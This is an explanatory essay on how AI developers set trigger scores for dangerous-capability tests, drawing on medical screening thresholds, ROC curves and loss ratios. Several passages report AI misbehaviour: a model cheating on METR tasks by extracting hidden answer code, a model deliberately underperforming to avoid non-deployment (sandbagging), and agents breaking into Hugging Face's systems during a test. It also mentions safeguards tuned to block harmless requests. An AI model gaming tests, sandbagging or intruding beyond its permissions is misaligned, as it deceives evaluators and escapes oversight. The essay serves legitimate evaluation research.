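Gaps also differ between kinds of task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI researchers raised token budgets from the usual published level to a much higher one. Scores rose by about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, with a spread of 11 points across models. They rose by less than half a point on HealthBench, a medical test, and on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test whose usual budget is already large. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes two models that achieved nearly all their successes on hacking tasks within 2.5 million tokens and gained almost nothing when allowed 5 million. This is compatible with AISI's finding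 that about 8% of its tasks were solved only above 10 million tokens, because scores can rise again after a flat stretch.

AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an attack. Wei and colleagues likewise expect hacking ability to respond well to effort, because an intruder usually knows at once whether the break-in worked. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that success on Cybench, a hacking test, rose with spending, but on a defensive test of investigating security incidents, runs that cost more did not necessarily score higher.

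### One model, several scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. It doesn't measure a dangerous ability, but it clearly shows how the set-up affects scores, because ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the same model under two harnesses (the software that connects a model to a test). The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations.

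| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter, a gap of 37 points. At low reasoning effort, the gap is more than 80 points. The adapter also cost less at every setting. Reasoning effort strongly affected the score with the Standard harness but hardly changed it with the adapter, although scores so close to 100% have little room to vary.

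Both figures are useful, but for different purposes. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it gives every company's model the same conditions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which had spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness. A danger test should instead use the best set-up available for each model, since someone misusing a model has no reason to give up the features that make it work well.

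The scoring rule can matter as much as the set-up. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. That interval was so wide because discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

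The interval under METR's usual rule excludes both of the other estimates. It accounts for chance, but not for the choice of rule. With a trigger at 40 hours, the model would have stayed below it under the usual rule but set it off under the other two. The estimate may be too low if cheated tasks count as failures, since the model might have solved some of them honestly, or too high if they count as successes, since the model may lack the ability to do so.

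METR considers none of the three figures robust. Instead, it used other test scores, supplied by OpenAI, and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It also believes that prompts and task wording affect how often a model cheats, so a different set-up might have produced more usable runs.

### Underperforming on purpose

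A model may also score low on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes two experiments. In one, researchers told a model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might reveal dangerous information, and it did. That shows only that a model can follow such an instruction. In the other, they gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half the answers right. It scored worse than it did without that warning, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. This is closer to the real worry, that a model will underperform without being told to, although the researchers still supplied both the goal and the reason to fail.

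The usual statistics don't show what a model can do if it is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. For example, the exact bounds for ten straight failures apply only to its success rate while sandbagging.

One proposed remedy is to fine-tune the model on correct solutions, which trains it to show its ability. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this may work where people can supply the solutions, as with known security flaws, but argue that it can't work for abilities beyond human ones, because nobody has examples to train on. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trains some models to underperform on certain tests, and another team tries to find out which models those are.

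### A trigger that allows for the gap

For ordinary weak elicitation, a developer can lower the trigger by the expected gap and then add a margin for what remains uncertain. If the gap and the sampling error both follow bell curves and are independent, the minimax rule becomes

trigger = danger level − expected gap − z × √(sampling error² + gap SD²)

Suppose that a model is dangerous if a determined user could get it to succeed on 50% of tasks. The developer expects its testers to fall 15 points short of such a user, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The sampling error is 7 points, about what 50 independent runs give. With a loss ratio of 19, the acceptable risk of missing a model at the danger level is again 5%, and z is 1.64. The combined error is √(7² + 5²), or 8.6 points, so

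trigger = 50 − 15 − 1.64 × 8.6 = 21%

A trigger that allowed only for sampling error would be 38.5%. The table shows the chance that a model sets off each trigger, depending on the score a determined user could get from the model.

| Success rate a determined user could reach | Trigger at 50% | Trigger at 38.5% | Trigger at 21% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | under 1% | under 1% | 25% |
| 40% | under 1% | 6% | 69% |
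| 50% (the danger level) | 4% | 34% | 95% |
| 60% | 28% | 78% | over 99% |

The developer who corrects only for sampling error intends to miss 5% of models at the danger level and actually misses 66%.

More testing of the same kind helps only a little. With 200 runs instead of 50, the sampling error halves and the trigger rises to 25%. With unlimited runs it would rise to only 27%. If the developer instead kept 50 runs and put the effort into better elicitation, halving both the expected gap and its standard deviation, the trigger could rise to 30% with the same risk of missing a danger.

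The 15-point gap and its spread of 5 points are both assumptions, and the spread has less support. If the gap instead matched the gains on FrontierMath, 12 points with a spread of 11, the trigger would fall to about 17%. The bell curve also treats very large gaps as almost impossible, but GPT-4 Turbo's score on one test rose from 5% to 71%. If the danger level on that test had been 50%, the developer would have cleared the model, because its first score was far below a trigger of 21%.

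The size of the gap also depends on whom the test is meant to guard against. Barnett and Thiergart argue that testers can rule out misuse only if they are better than attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities. Testers have some advantages, such as access to versions of the model without safety training, but they lose these if somebody steals or publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. They may also be unable to match a state attacker. Google DeepMind's paper describes a requirement to outdo every likely attacker as too conservative and leaves open how much effort is enough.

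*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to match its elicitation to the resources of the attackers it has in mind. The reviewers scored the promise 75% and asked the developer to state what resources it assumes attackers have and how much computing it uses for fine-tuning. Without those figures, outsiders can't estimate the gap between the developer's elicitation and what attackers could do.

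### Safety buffers

Developers also need to allow for gains made after a test, because a model may improve with further training and users may find better ways to run it before the next test. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. To cover the time between tests, it planned "early warning evaluations" that would leave a safety buffer before a model reached a critical capability level, the company's term for a dangerous threshold.

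Barnett and Thiergart report that Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy also discussed a buffer explicitly, while a later version and OpenAI's framework relied on the idea implicitly. Early-warning evaluations are still central to Google DeepMind's approach. When it released version 3.0 of its framework in September, the company said that it applies protections before a model reaches a critical level, which limits the harm if a test fails to detect that the model has reached one (Google DeepMind, 2025). Version 3.1, released in April 2026, added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new levels but says that the framework still relies on the company's own judgment, with limited outside accountability.

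A buffer stated in compute or months has to be converted into points before it can be used to adjust a trigger. If the developer in the example thinks the model's score could rise by 10 points before the next test, the trigger falls from 21% to 11%. The developer could estimate that rise from how fast scores rose between past tests, but that rate also depends on elicitation. AISI found that the trend in cyber time horizons for models from the past year was about 60% steeper with the larger token budget. If horizons double every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated earlier with the smaller budget, a six-month buffer has to cover growth by a factor of 2.4. If the real trend is 60% steeper, it has to cover a factor of 4.1.

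Barnett and Thiergart call the assumptions behind these buffers poorly supported. A buffer works only if a milder ability appears long enough before the dangerous one for a test to find it. They point out that the two may appear together, for instance if the same advance in training or elicitation produces both. In that case a lower trigger gives no warning, because the score may go from harmless to dangerous between two tests.

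### If every new model sets off the alarm

A large buffer can set the trigger too low to separate dangerous models from safe ones. At 11%, almost any capable new model would set it off. Gekker and colleagues warn that a test that is too strict restricts useful models and may lose its credibility before a real danger appears. In the worked example, if the gap's standard deviation were 20 points instead of 5, the trigger would fall to about zero, and even a model that failed every task could not be cleared.

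A developer in that position has learned that its test can't show a model to be safe. Raising the trigger until alarms become rare wouldn't change that, and the developer would be accepting more missed dangers without having decided that a miss does less harm. A licensing board would do much the same if it lowered its pass mark to fill vacancies.

The better solution is to reduce the uncertainty, which shrinks the buffer. If the developer in the example halves both the gap and its standard deviation and uses 200 runs, the trigger rises from 21% to 35%. The risk of missing a model at the danger level stays at 5%, and the chance of a false alarm for a model at 30% drops from 25% to under 1%. A model at 40% would still set off the alarm a quarter of the time.

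A developer can tolerate many of those remaining alarms if they lead only to another round of testing with stronger elicitation. If they delay a release or trigger the full safeguards, the developer has more reason to do the stronger elicitation before the first test.

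## How does medical screening choose its threshold?

Medical screeners look for a disease in people who mostly don't have it. They choose a threshold on a test's scale, such as a level in a blood sample, and call back everybody at or above it. Missing a sick person is usually worse than alarming a healthy one, so a cautious screener lowers the threshold. A cautious AI developer likewise lowers the trigger score on a capability test, whereas a cautious licensing board raises its pass mark. Biopsies and years of follow-up usually show who was really sick, so screeners can count their errors, while developers and boards have to estimate theirs from a model of test scores.

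### Sensitivity, specificity and the ROC curve

Sensitivity, or the hit rate, is the share of sick people a test flags. Specificity is the share of healthy people it clears, and the false-alarm rate is 1 − specificity. Screeners need both sensitivity and specificity because, as on an exam, a single accuracy figure doesn't show which kind of error is more common.

Metz (1979), in *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation*, gives an invented example of 1,200 people, 200 of them sick. Test A flags 140 of the sick (a 70% hit rate) and 100 of the healthy (a 10% false-alarm rate), while test B flags 80 of the sick (40%) and 40 of the healthy (4%). Both tests classify about 87% of people correctly. Test A misses 60 fewer cases and raises 60 more false alarms, so it does less harm whenever a missed case is worse than a false alarm.

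Test A might not be the better test. Its users may have chosen a lower threshold, and test B might do as well if its users lowered theirs. To find out, a statistician moves each test's threshold from strict to lenient and plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every step. The result is the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve, a name from the theory of detecting electronic signals. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the test flags nobody, and ends at the top right, where it flags everybody. A useless test gives a straight diagonal line, because it flags sick and healthy people equally often. The better the test, the further the curve bows above the diagonal.

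The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen sick person scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. It is 0.5 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. The area doesn't change when the threshold moves, so it measures how well the test separates the two groups, wherever the threshold is set.

### The best point on the curve

Suppose that a false alarm costs 1 and a missed case costs L. If the screener lowers the threshold slightly, the hit rate rises by a small amount, ΔH, and the false-alarm rate by ΔF. Per person screened, the change saves prevalence × L × ΔH and costs (1 − prevalence) × ΔF. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile until the saving no longer exceeds the cost, which happens where

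slope of the curve = ΔH/ΔF = ((1 − prevalence)/prevalence) / L

The curve is steepest at the strict end and flattens towards the lenient end, so a common disease or a large L, which makes the best slope small, also makes the best threshold low. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, trace the formula to a 1954 paper on signal detection. Their version also counts the benefits of correct decisions, but it is equivalent if L measures each error against the correct decision it replaced.

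The slope at any threshold is also a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a sick person is than a healthy one to get exactly that score. The rule therefore matches the Bayes rule for exams, written in odds instead of probabilities.

Suppose that 2% of people have a disease, so (1 − prevalence)/prevalence is 49. Suppose also that test scores follow a bell curve both in people with the disease and in people without it, and that the two averages are 1.5 standard deviations apart, which makes the area under the ROC curve 0.86. The best thresholds then give these results.

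| Loss ratio (L) | Best slope | Sick people flagged | Healthy people flagged | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9 | 38% | 4% | 18% |
| 50 | 0.98 | 78% | 23% | 6% |
| 100 | 0.49 | 89% | 39% | 4% |
| 500 | 0.098 | 99% | 79% | 2.5% |

At L = 500, the best threshold is so low that the test is little better than flagging everybody. Of every 1,000 people screened, the screener flags 772 healthy ones and misses about 0.2 sick ones, for a total loss of about 880. Flagging all 1,000 without a test would give a loss of 980. One in 40 of the people flagged is sick, compared with one in 50 in the whole population.

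A better test helps far more. If the two averages were 3 standard deviations apart, the best threshold at L = 500 would still catch 99% of cases but flag only 23% of healthy people, and the loss would fall from 880 to about 344. At L = 50, the better test would catch 93% of cases and flag 7% of healthy people, whereas the original test would have to flag half of all healthy people to catch 93% of cases.

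Swets and colleagues describe a real improvement of this kind. Six general radiologists judged whether abnormalities on 118 mammograms (breast X-rays) were malignant. Months later they judged the same images again, using a checklist of features and a computer's estimate of the probability of cancer based on their ratings of those features. The area under their combined curve rose from 0.81 to 0.87. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, the hit rate rose from 67% to 80%. If the scores followed bell curves, the unaided radiologists could have reached 80% only by raising their false-alarm rate to about 35%. Swets and colleagues caution that the gain may since have shrunk, because needle biopsies have made false alarms less serious and doctors may have lowered their thresholds in response.

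### Thresholds that nobody adjusted

Swets (1992) complained in *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics* that many practical fields did not even appreciate the idea of fitting a threshold to the situation. His examples were HIV tests and inspections for flaws in aircraft.

The later article with Dawes and Monahan gives figures for three HIV blood tests. Manufacturers had chosen the thresholds for screening donated blood, and nobody changed them when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people, or adjusted them for different populations. Estimated infection rates ranged from 30 per 100,000 among low-risk blood donors to 45,000 per 100,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. With equal losses, the best slope is above 3,000 for the donors and close to 1 for the clinic visitors.

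Two of the tests had the same area under the curve, 0.97, but different thresholds. One caught 95% of infections with a false-alarm rate of 17%, and the other caught 92% with a rate of 5%. The lenient threshold caught 3 more of every 100 infected people and falsely flagged 12 more of every 100 uninfected people. At the methadone clinics, using the lenient threshold reduces total harm if a missed infection is at least five times as bad as a false alarm. Among low-risk donors, a miss would have to be more than 13,000 times as bad.

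When a condition is very rare, almost all the alarms from even a good test are false. Swets and colleagues cite an estimate that a detector of plastic explosives in luggage, with a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, would have raised 5 million false alarms for every true one in normal use.

The slope rule assumes that each false alarm does the same harm however many there are. This assumption fails when people stop responding to alarms. Aviation officials have asked whether one real alarm in 20 is enough to keep pilots reacting quickly to cockpit warnings. The US Federal Aviation Administration once ordered airlines to switch off collision-warning devices because they distracted pilots and controllers. In the example with 2% prevalence, about one alarm in 16 is real at L = 50 and one in 40 at L = 500. If doctors began to ignore alarms at the L = 500 threshold, the screener would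 catch fewer cases than the table shows.

### Treatment thresholds

Screeners decide whom to call back, and doctors then have to decide whom to treat, often without being certain of the diagnosis. Pauker and Kassirer introduced the treatment threshold in 1975, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, a study from rural Burkina Faso. Let B be the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, H the net harm of treating one who doesn't, and p the probability of disease. The doctor should treat when

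p > 1/(1 + B/H)

This is the same rule as for applying safeguards to an AI model, with B/H in place of L, because B is what a sick patient loses by going untreated. In an example from *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*, missing a cancer is four times as harmful as an unnecessary invasive procedure, so the patient should have the procedure if the risk of cancer is above 20%. The threshold varies widely between diseases. Doctors may treat malaria even when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be almost certain that a patient has lung cancer before they start chemotherapy (*Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, 2023).

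Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) added the choice of whether to test at all. The doctor should neither test nor treat when the probability of disease is below a "testing" threshold, treat without testing when it is above a "test-treatment" threshold, and test only in between, where the result can change the decision. A book from the National Academies Press gives the example of a patient whose probability of disease will be 98% after an abnormal exercise test and 76% after a normal one. A doctor whose treatment threshold is 50% would treat this patient whatever the result.

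This range can be narrow. When the 1.5-SD test's threshold is set for L = 50, a positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 3.4 and a negative result divides them by 3.5. If the test is free and harmless, it can change the decision only for people whose probability of disease before testing is between about 0.6% and 6.5%.

Doctors have not made much use of the model. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, report that its thresholds have usually seemed implausibly far from those that doctors act on. They attribute part of the difference to double counting, which occurs when the event that a treatment should prevent also defines the disease. A recurrent blood clot is both the diagnosis and the harm, so its probability enters the calculation twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues instead treat the patient's tendency to form clots as certain and calculate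 how high the risk of another clot must be:

risk threshold = harm of treatment / share of events that treatment prevents

Suppose a blood thinner causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients and prevents 80% of new clots. Treatment is then worthwhile if the risk of a new clot is above 2.5%, or above 5% for a patient who considers a serious bleed twice as bad as a clot. The corrected threshold is never higher than the original model's.

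### Decision curves

Doctors and patients often disagree about L, which makes it hard to name one best threshold. Decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, compares tests over a whole range of loss ratios instead. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* gives the formula for a test's net benefit:

net benefit = hit rate × prevalence − false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence) × w

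Here w, which equals 1/L, is the odds at the threshold probability, the lowest probability of disease at which somebody would act. If L is 50, a doctor should act once the probability of disease reaches about 2%, and 50 false alarms cancel out the benefit of one case caught. The analyst calculates net benefit at each plausible threshold probability and compares it with the net benefit of flagging everybody and of flagging nobody. The table shows this comparison for the two tests in the 2% example. It gives net benefit as cases caught per 1,000 people, after the deduction for false alarms. Flagging nobody always gives zero.

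| L | Threshold probability | Flag everybody | Test with averages 1.5 SD apart | Test with averages 3 SD apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | −78 | 4.1 | 14.6 |
| 50 | 2.0% | 0.4 | 11.0 | 17.4 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 10.2 | 14.0 | 18.2 |
| 500 | 0.2% | 18.0 | 18.2 | 19.3 |

The weaker test is most useful at L = 50, where it gains 10.6 cases over the better of the two simple policies, compared with only 0.2 at L = 500. The stronger test has the higher net benefit in every row, so a clinic can choose it without settling on a value for L. If two curves crossed within the plausible range of L, the clinic would have to narrow that range before choosing.

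Decision curves also help when other measures of a model's quality conflict. *Decision curve analysis* (2023) describes two models that predict whether a biopsy will find prostate cancer. One has a larger area under its ROC curve, 0.67 against 0.61, but its predicted risks are somewhat inaccurate. Net benefit reflects both properties, because a doctor who acts on an inaccurate risk flags the wrong number of patients.

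### How often different countries recall women

Thresholds in breast screening vary widely between countries. A radiologist reads each mammogram and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. *Can mechanical imaging increase the specificity of mammography screening?* cites a comparison in which the recall rate was 9.1% in the United States, 4.2% in Spain and 3.2% in Norway. Screening found cancer in 0.4% to 0.55% of women per round, so about 90% of recalls were false alarms. In an older comparison in *Radiologists’ Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, recall rates for first screenings alone ranged from 1.4% in the Netherlands to 15% in the United States. *Breast Cancer in Asia* gives a recall rate of 19.1% at specialist hospitals in South Korea, and reports that China ended an organised programme because of false alarms and cost.

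These differences add up over repeated screenings. About 20% of European women who have ten screenings, one every two years, will have at least one false alarm, according to estimates in *Risk of breast cancer after false‐positive results in mammographic screening*. In the United States, the figure after ten years is 42% with screening every two years and 61% with annual screening.

Recalling more women would be justified if it found enough additional cancers. Earlier international comparisons found that high recall rates did not significantly raise detection, though *Subsequent mammography reduces recall and increases breast cancer detection* (2025) calls the evidence conflicting. Countries are also hard to compare, because cancer is more common in some than in others. In *Comparisons of assessment pathways after abnormal mammography screening* (2024), Spain had a lower rate of cancers found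 at screening than Denmark or Norway, but also a lower rate of cancers that appeared between screenings. If Spanish radiologists had simply missed more cancers, the rate between screenings would probably have been higher.

Data from within one country avoid much of this problem. Blanks, Wallis and colleagues modelled 11.3 million English screening tests, with additional Dutch data (*British Society of Breast Radiology Annual Scientific Meeting 2018*). Detection fell off increasingly when recall rates were below 4.6% at a woman's first screening or 2.6% at later ones. *An analysis of screen-detected invasive cancers by grade* reports a model in which recall rates of 7% at first screenings and 4% at later ones were enough to find 99% of the cancers that English screening could detect. Recalling more women found very few more, mainly abnormal cells of low or intermediate grade that had not spread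 beyond the milk ducts.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the loss ratio that would justify a high recall rate. Suppose that 50 women in every 10,000 have a cancer that screening could find, and that a recall rate of 4% finds 99% of them. Raising the rate to the American 9.1% would recall 510 more women and find at most 0.5 more cancers. The extra recalls are worthwhile only if missing one of these cancers is at least about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because it applies an English curve to an American rate.

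European guidelines recommend recalling 3% to 5% of women, or 7% in a programme's first round. Such a target is easier to monitor than a loss ratio, but a radiologist can meet it and still read mammograms badly. *Flemish breast cancer screening programme* reports that recall at later screenings fell by an average of 5% a year between 2002 and 2016 while the detection rate stayed the same. Either radiologists became better at reading mammograms, or many of the earlier recalls had been on the flat part of the curve, where recalling more women finds almost no more cancers.

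### Known cases and reference models

The slope rule also applies to AI capability tests, with prevalence replaced by the probability, before the test, that the model has reached the dangerous level. Kaur derives an equivalent rule, under which a model can be cleared only if a clean result multiplies the odds that it is unsafe by no more than 1/(L × prior odds). With even prior odds and L = 100, the result has to cut those odds by a factor of 100, which takes 915 clean prompts if the test must distinguish a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5%.

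A high enough prior probability can justify safeguards whatever the test result. Suppose L is 50 and the developer already considers a new model 20% likely to be dangerous. On a test like the 1.5-SD one, with its trigger set for a 2% prior, a negative result lowers that probability only to about 7%, still above the 2% at which safeguards become justified. With a lower trigger, a negative result could clear the model, but the best trigger for this prior would flag more than four-fifths of harmless models.

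Developers have much more trouble drawing the curve itself. As Metz says, judging the quality of diagnostic decisions requires knowing the correct answers, and he suggests that about 100 cases are enough for useful conclusions. There are far too few confirmed dangerous models for that. If a test flagged four of five such models, the exact 95% confidence interval for its hit rate would run from 28% to 99%.

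Aircraft inspection has a similar shortage, because the only reliable way to confirm whether a metal part is cracked is to destroy it. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and had 254 technicians inspect them. False-alarm rates ranged from zero to almost 100%, and accuracy varied widely between bases. The study depended on having one set of specimens whose condition could be established, and AI testers have no comparable set.

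Swets and colleagues add that researchers must not use the test under study to help decide which cases are positive, because they would then be checking the test partly against its own results. A developer that declares a model dangerous mainly because it set off a trigger can't use that model to show how well the trigger works.

A partial substitute is a reference model, which the developer builds to have the dangerous ability, for instance by training it on correct solutions. Kaur calls this a positive control. Testers run their whole procedure on it and count how often they find the ability. Laboratories seldom publish the resulting rate.

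The hit rate is not enough by itself, since a test that fires equally often on safe and dangerous models carries no evidence. Kaur measures how much one clean result contributes by

κ = |log₂((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀))|

where q₁ is the chance that the procedure finds the ability in a dangerous model and q₀ the chance that it reports the ability in an acceptable one. The unit is the bit, and one bit halves the odds that the model is dangerous. If both rates are 90%, κ is zero, which in ROC terms is a point on the diagonal. In another of Kaur's illustrations, q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 85%, and five independent campaigns that find nothing contribute 2.9 bits. The expert campaign with rates of 90% and 10%, which cuts the odds by a factor of nine, contributes 3.2 bits by itself. Companies that buy cockpit warning systems make the mistake Kaur warns of when they specify a high hit rate and no limit on false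 alarms.

The measure κ covers only clean results, and changing the threshold can make these more informative while making alarms less so. In the 2% example, if the threshold moves from the best one for L = 50 to the best one for L = 500, a clean result divides the odds of disease by 20 instead of 3.5, but an alarm multiplies them by only 1.3 instead of 3.4. A developer with a very low trigger can therefore rely on its clean results but learns little from its alarms.

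Kaur thinks q₀ is harder to estimate than q₁, because testers need models known to be acceptable. Old, weak models are available, but they make the test look better than it is. Metz describes a similar problem in medicine, where the ROC curve depends on the mix of cases in the study if early disease is harder to detect than advanced disease. A reference model with an obvious form of the ability is like a patient with advanced disease. The most useful pair of reference models would be one just above the dangerous level and one just below it, but the developer must already know where that level is to build them.

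## How much worse is a missed dangerous model than a false alarm?

The loss ratios in the AI examples so far, from 5 to 100, were illustrations. A developer that sets a real trigger needs a ratio for its own model, and it can't get one by counting past errors, as breast screeners can. It has to estimate how much harm each error would do, and the two errors harm different people.

### What each error costs, and who pays

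If a developer clears a dangerous model, the public bears most of the harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, has a threshold for models that could significantly help a team make chemical or biological weapons with the potential for far more damage than COVID-19. Clearing such a model by mistake leads to disaster only if somebody wants to do harm, gets the model to help, and carries out an attack that existing defences fail to stop. The expected harm from the error is therefore the damage from a disaster multiplied by how much the unprotected model raises the chance of one.

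A false alarm first affects the developer, who loses time and computing. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It also estimated that its monitoring systems used about 20% as much computing as the work they monitored. OpenAI took some of these steps because its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test, and Astra turned out to meet the Critical level, so this was not a false alarm. But a company that took the same steps over a harmless model would lose just as much time and computing.

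Precautions also burden users. OpenAI warned that Astra's safety checks would sometimes stop legitimate work, and at first it gave only a small group of testers access to the model's advanced cybersecurity functions. Other defenders, who might have used those functions to find and fix flaws, had to wait. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the general-release version of its Mythos 5 model, it said it had deliberately tuned the safeguards to be cautious and that they would sometimes block harmless requests.

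Repeated precaution can also weaken a developer's warnings. Anthropic (2026) explains that it applied safeguards whenever it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, but that this uncertainty gave it only a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

Suppose, for illustration, that a disaster would do $10 trillion of damage and that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards raises its chance by one percentage point. A missed danger then costs $100 billion on average. If a false alarm costs the developer $1 billion and its users another $1 billion, L is 50, and the developer should apply safeguards once the model is 2% likely to be dangerous. But the developer would bear only part of the $100 billion, through lawsuits and lost customers. If its share were $2 billion, L would be 2 counting only its own costs, and it would do better to wait until the probability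 reached 33%.

The chance of disaster is the hardest figure to estimate, and a different estimate can reverse the result. If the model raised that chance by only 0.01 percentage points, a missed danger would cost $1 billion and L would be 0.5, so a false alarm would be the worse error. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024) argue that developers mostly ask whether an ability could cause large-scale harm and neglect how likely that is, which can make capability thresholds too strict. Harm may be unlikely because, for example, attackers have no access to the model or society has improved its defences.

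### How much a clean result has to prove

Kaur's rule from the last section turns a loss ratio into an amount of testing. A clean result justifies deployment only if

likelihood ratio ≤ 1/(L × prior odds)

With L = 100 and even odds, that takes 915 clean trials when the unsafe model's harm rate is 1% and the acceptable model's is 0.5%. If the acceptable model's rate is close to zero, about 460 are enough. Kaur uses 100 as an illustration, not as an estimate of how harmful the two errors are.

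The table gives the number of clean, independent trials needed to clear a model when the dangerous rate is 1% and a harmless model's rate is close to zero.

| Loss ratio (L) | Model 5% likely to be dangerous beforehand | 20% likely | 50% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | 92 | 230 |
| 100 | 166 | 321 | 459 |
| 1,000 | 395 | 550 | 688 |

In the top left cell, the model is so unlikely to be dangerous that the developer can release it without this test. In the other cells, a tenfold increase in L adds only about 230 trials. If each run costs $168, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's hardened network, those extra trials cost about $39,000, far less than any delay to a leading model. A tenfold drop in the dangerous rate, from 1% to 0.1%, raises the number of trials tenfold, from 459 to about 4,600 at L = 100. It therefore matters less if a developer and a critic disagree about whether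 L is 100 or 1,000 than if they disagree about which success rate counts as dangerous.

The rule depends on the product of the loss ratio L and the prior odds, so a developer who wants to release a model can make the test easier to pass by lowering either number. A loss ratio of 100 with prior odds of 1 to 10 requires the same evidence as a ratio of 10 with even odds. In a reporting template, Kaur asks developers to publish both figures so that outsiders can see which one made the test easier.

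### Risk thresholds

Koessler and colleagues propose that developers state how much risk is too much before they test a model. A risk threshold, unlike a capability threshold, limits the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, it might require that a system increase the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of economic damage by no more than a given number of percentage points.

A risk threshold is closer to what the public cares about, and it can use the same units for every kind of danger. Without one, a company might unknowingly set its capability thresholds for hacking and for biology at very different levels of risk, which amounts to using two loss ratios. Setting a limit beforehand also makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing the results, that the risk is acceptable.

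Koessler and colleagues still advise against letting risk thresholds decide alone, because estimates of AI risk are unreliable. There are few past incidents to learn from, so the estimates rest on risk models and expert judgement, which are unreliable for rare disasters. The necessary knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their AI models can do, and governments, which have intelligence on who might misuse them. If a low estimate allowed a release, a company would have a reason to choose assumptions that lowered the estimate. Tests of an AI model's abilities are much less uncertain, so Koessler and colleagues would base most decisions on them.

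They recommend that a developer first choose a risk threshold, then map the routes by which an ability could lead to harm, and finally set the capability threshold at the level of ability where the risk would exceed the risk threshold. Before a release, the developer can also compare a risk estimate directly with the risk threshold, as one consideration among several. If the estimate is above the threshold, the developer might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests.

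Their advice would let a company keep a capability threshold that its risk estimates show is too lax, if the ability brings large benefits or the company distrusts the estimates. Both reasons can be sound, but they also allow the after-the-fact judgement that a risk threshold was supposed to remove. A company could limit this by writing down beforehand which benefits would count.

Older industries still disagree about such limits after decades of setting them. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits on the yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people. Britain's rules for transporting dangerous substances accept a chance of one in a million, while Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels reject one in a billion and accept only one in 100 billion. Several industries also have a middle zone in which companies must keep reducing risk until the cost is "grossly disproportionate"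 to the benefit. This implies a loss ratio above 1, because a company can't stop when the next safety measure costs only slightly more than the harm it prevents.

### What developers do when they are unsure

A developer who applies safeguards to a model that it considers dangerous with probability p acts as if L were at least (1 − p)/p. This minimum is 4 when p is 20%, 19 when p is 5% and 99 when p is 1%. Companies describe their doubts in words rather than as probabilities, so we can tell from their decisions that they lean towards caution, but not by how much.

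| Decision | The company's finding | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Could not rule out that the model needed stronger safeguards | Applied them |
| Astra, 7 August 2026 | Could not rule out the Critical cyber level | Paused internal work that fell short of new security rules, and monitored every use of Astra with tools |
| Mythos 5, known weapons, June 2026 | Hard to say with full confidence | Treated the threshold as crossed |
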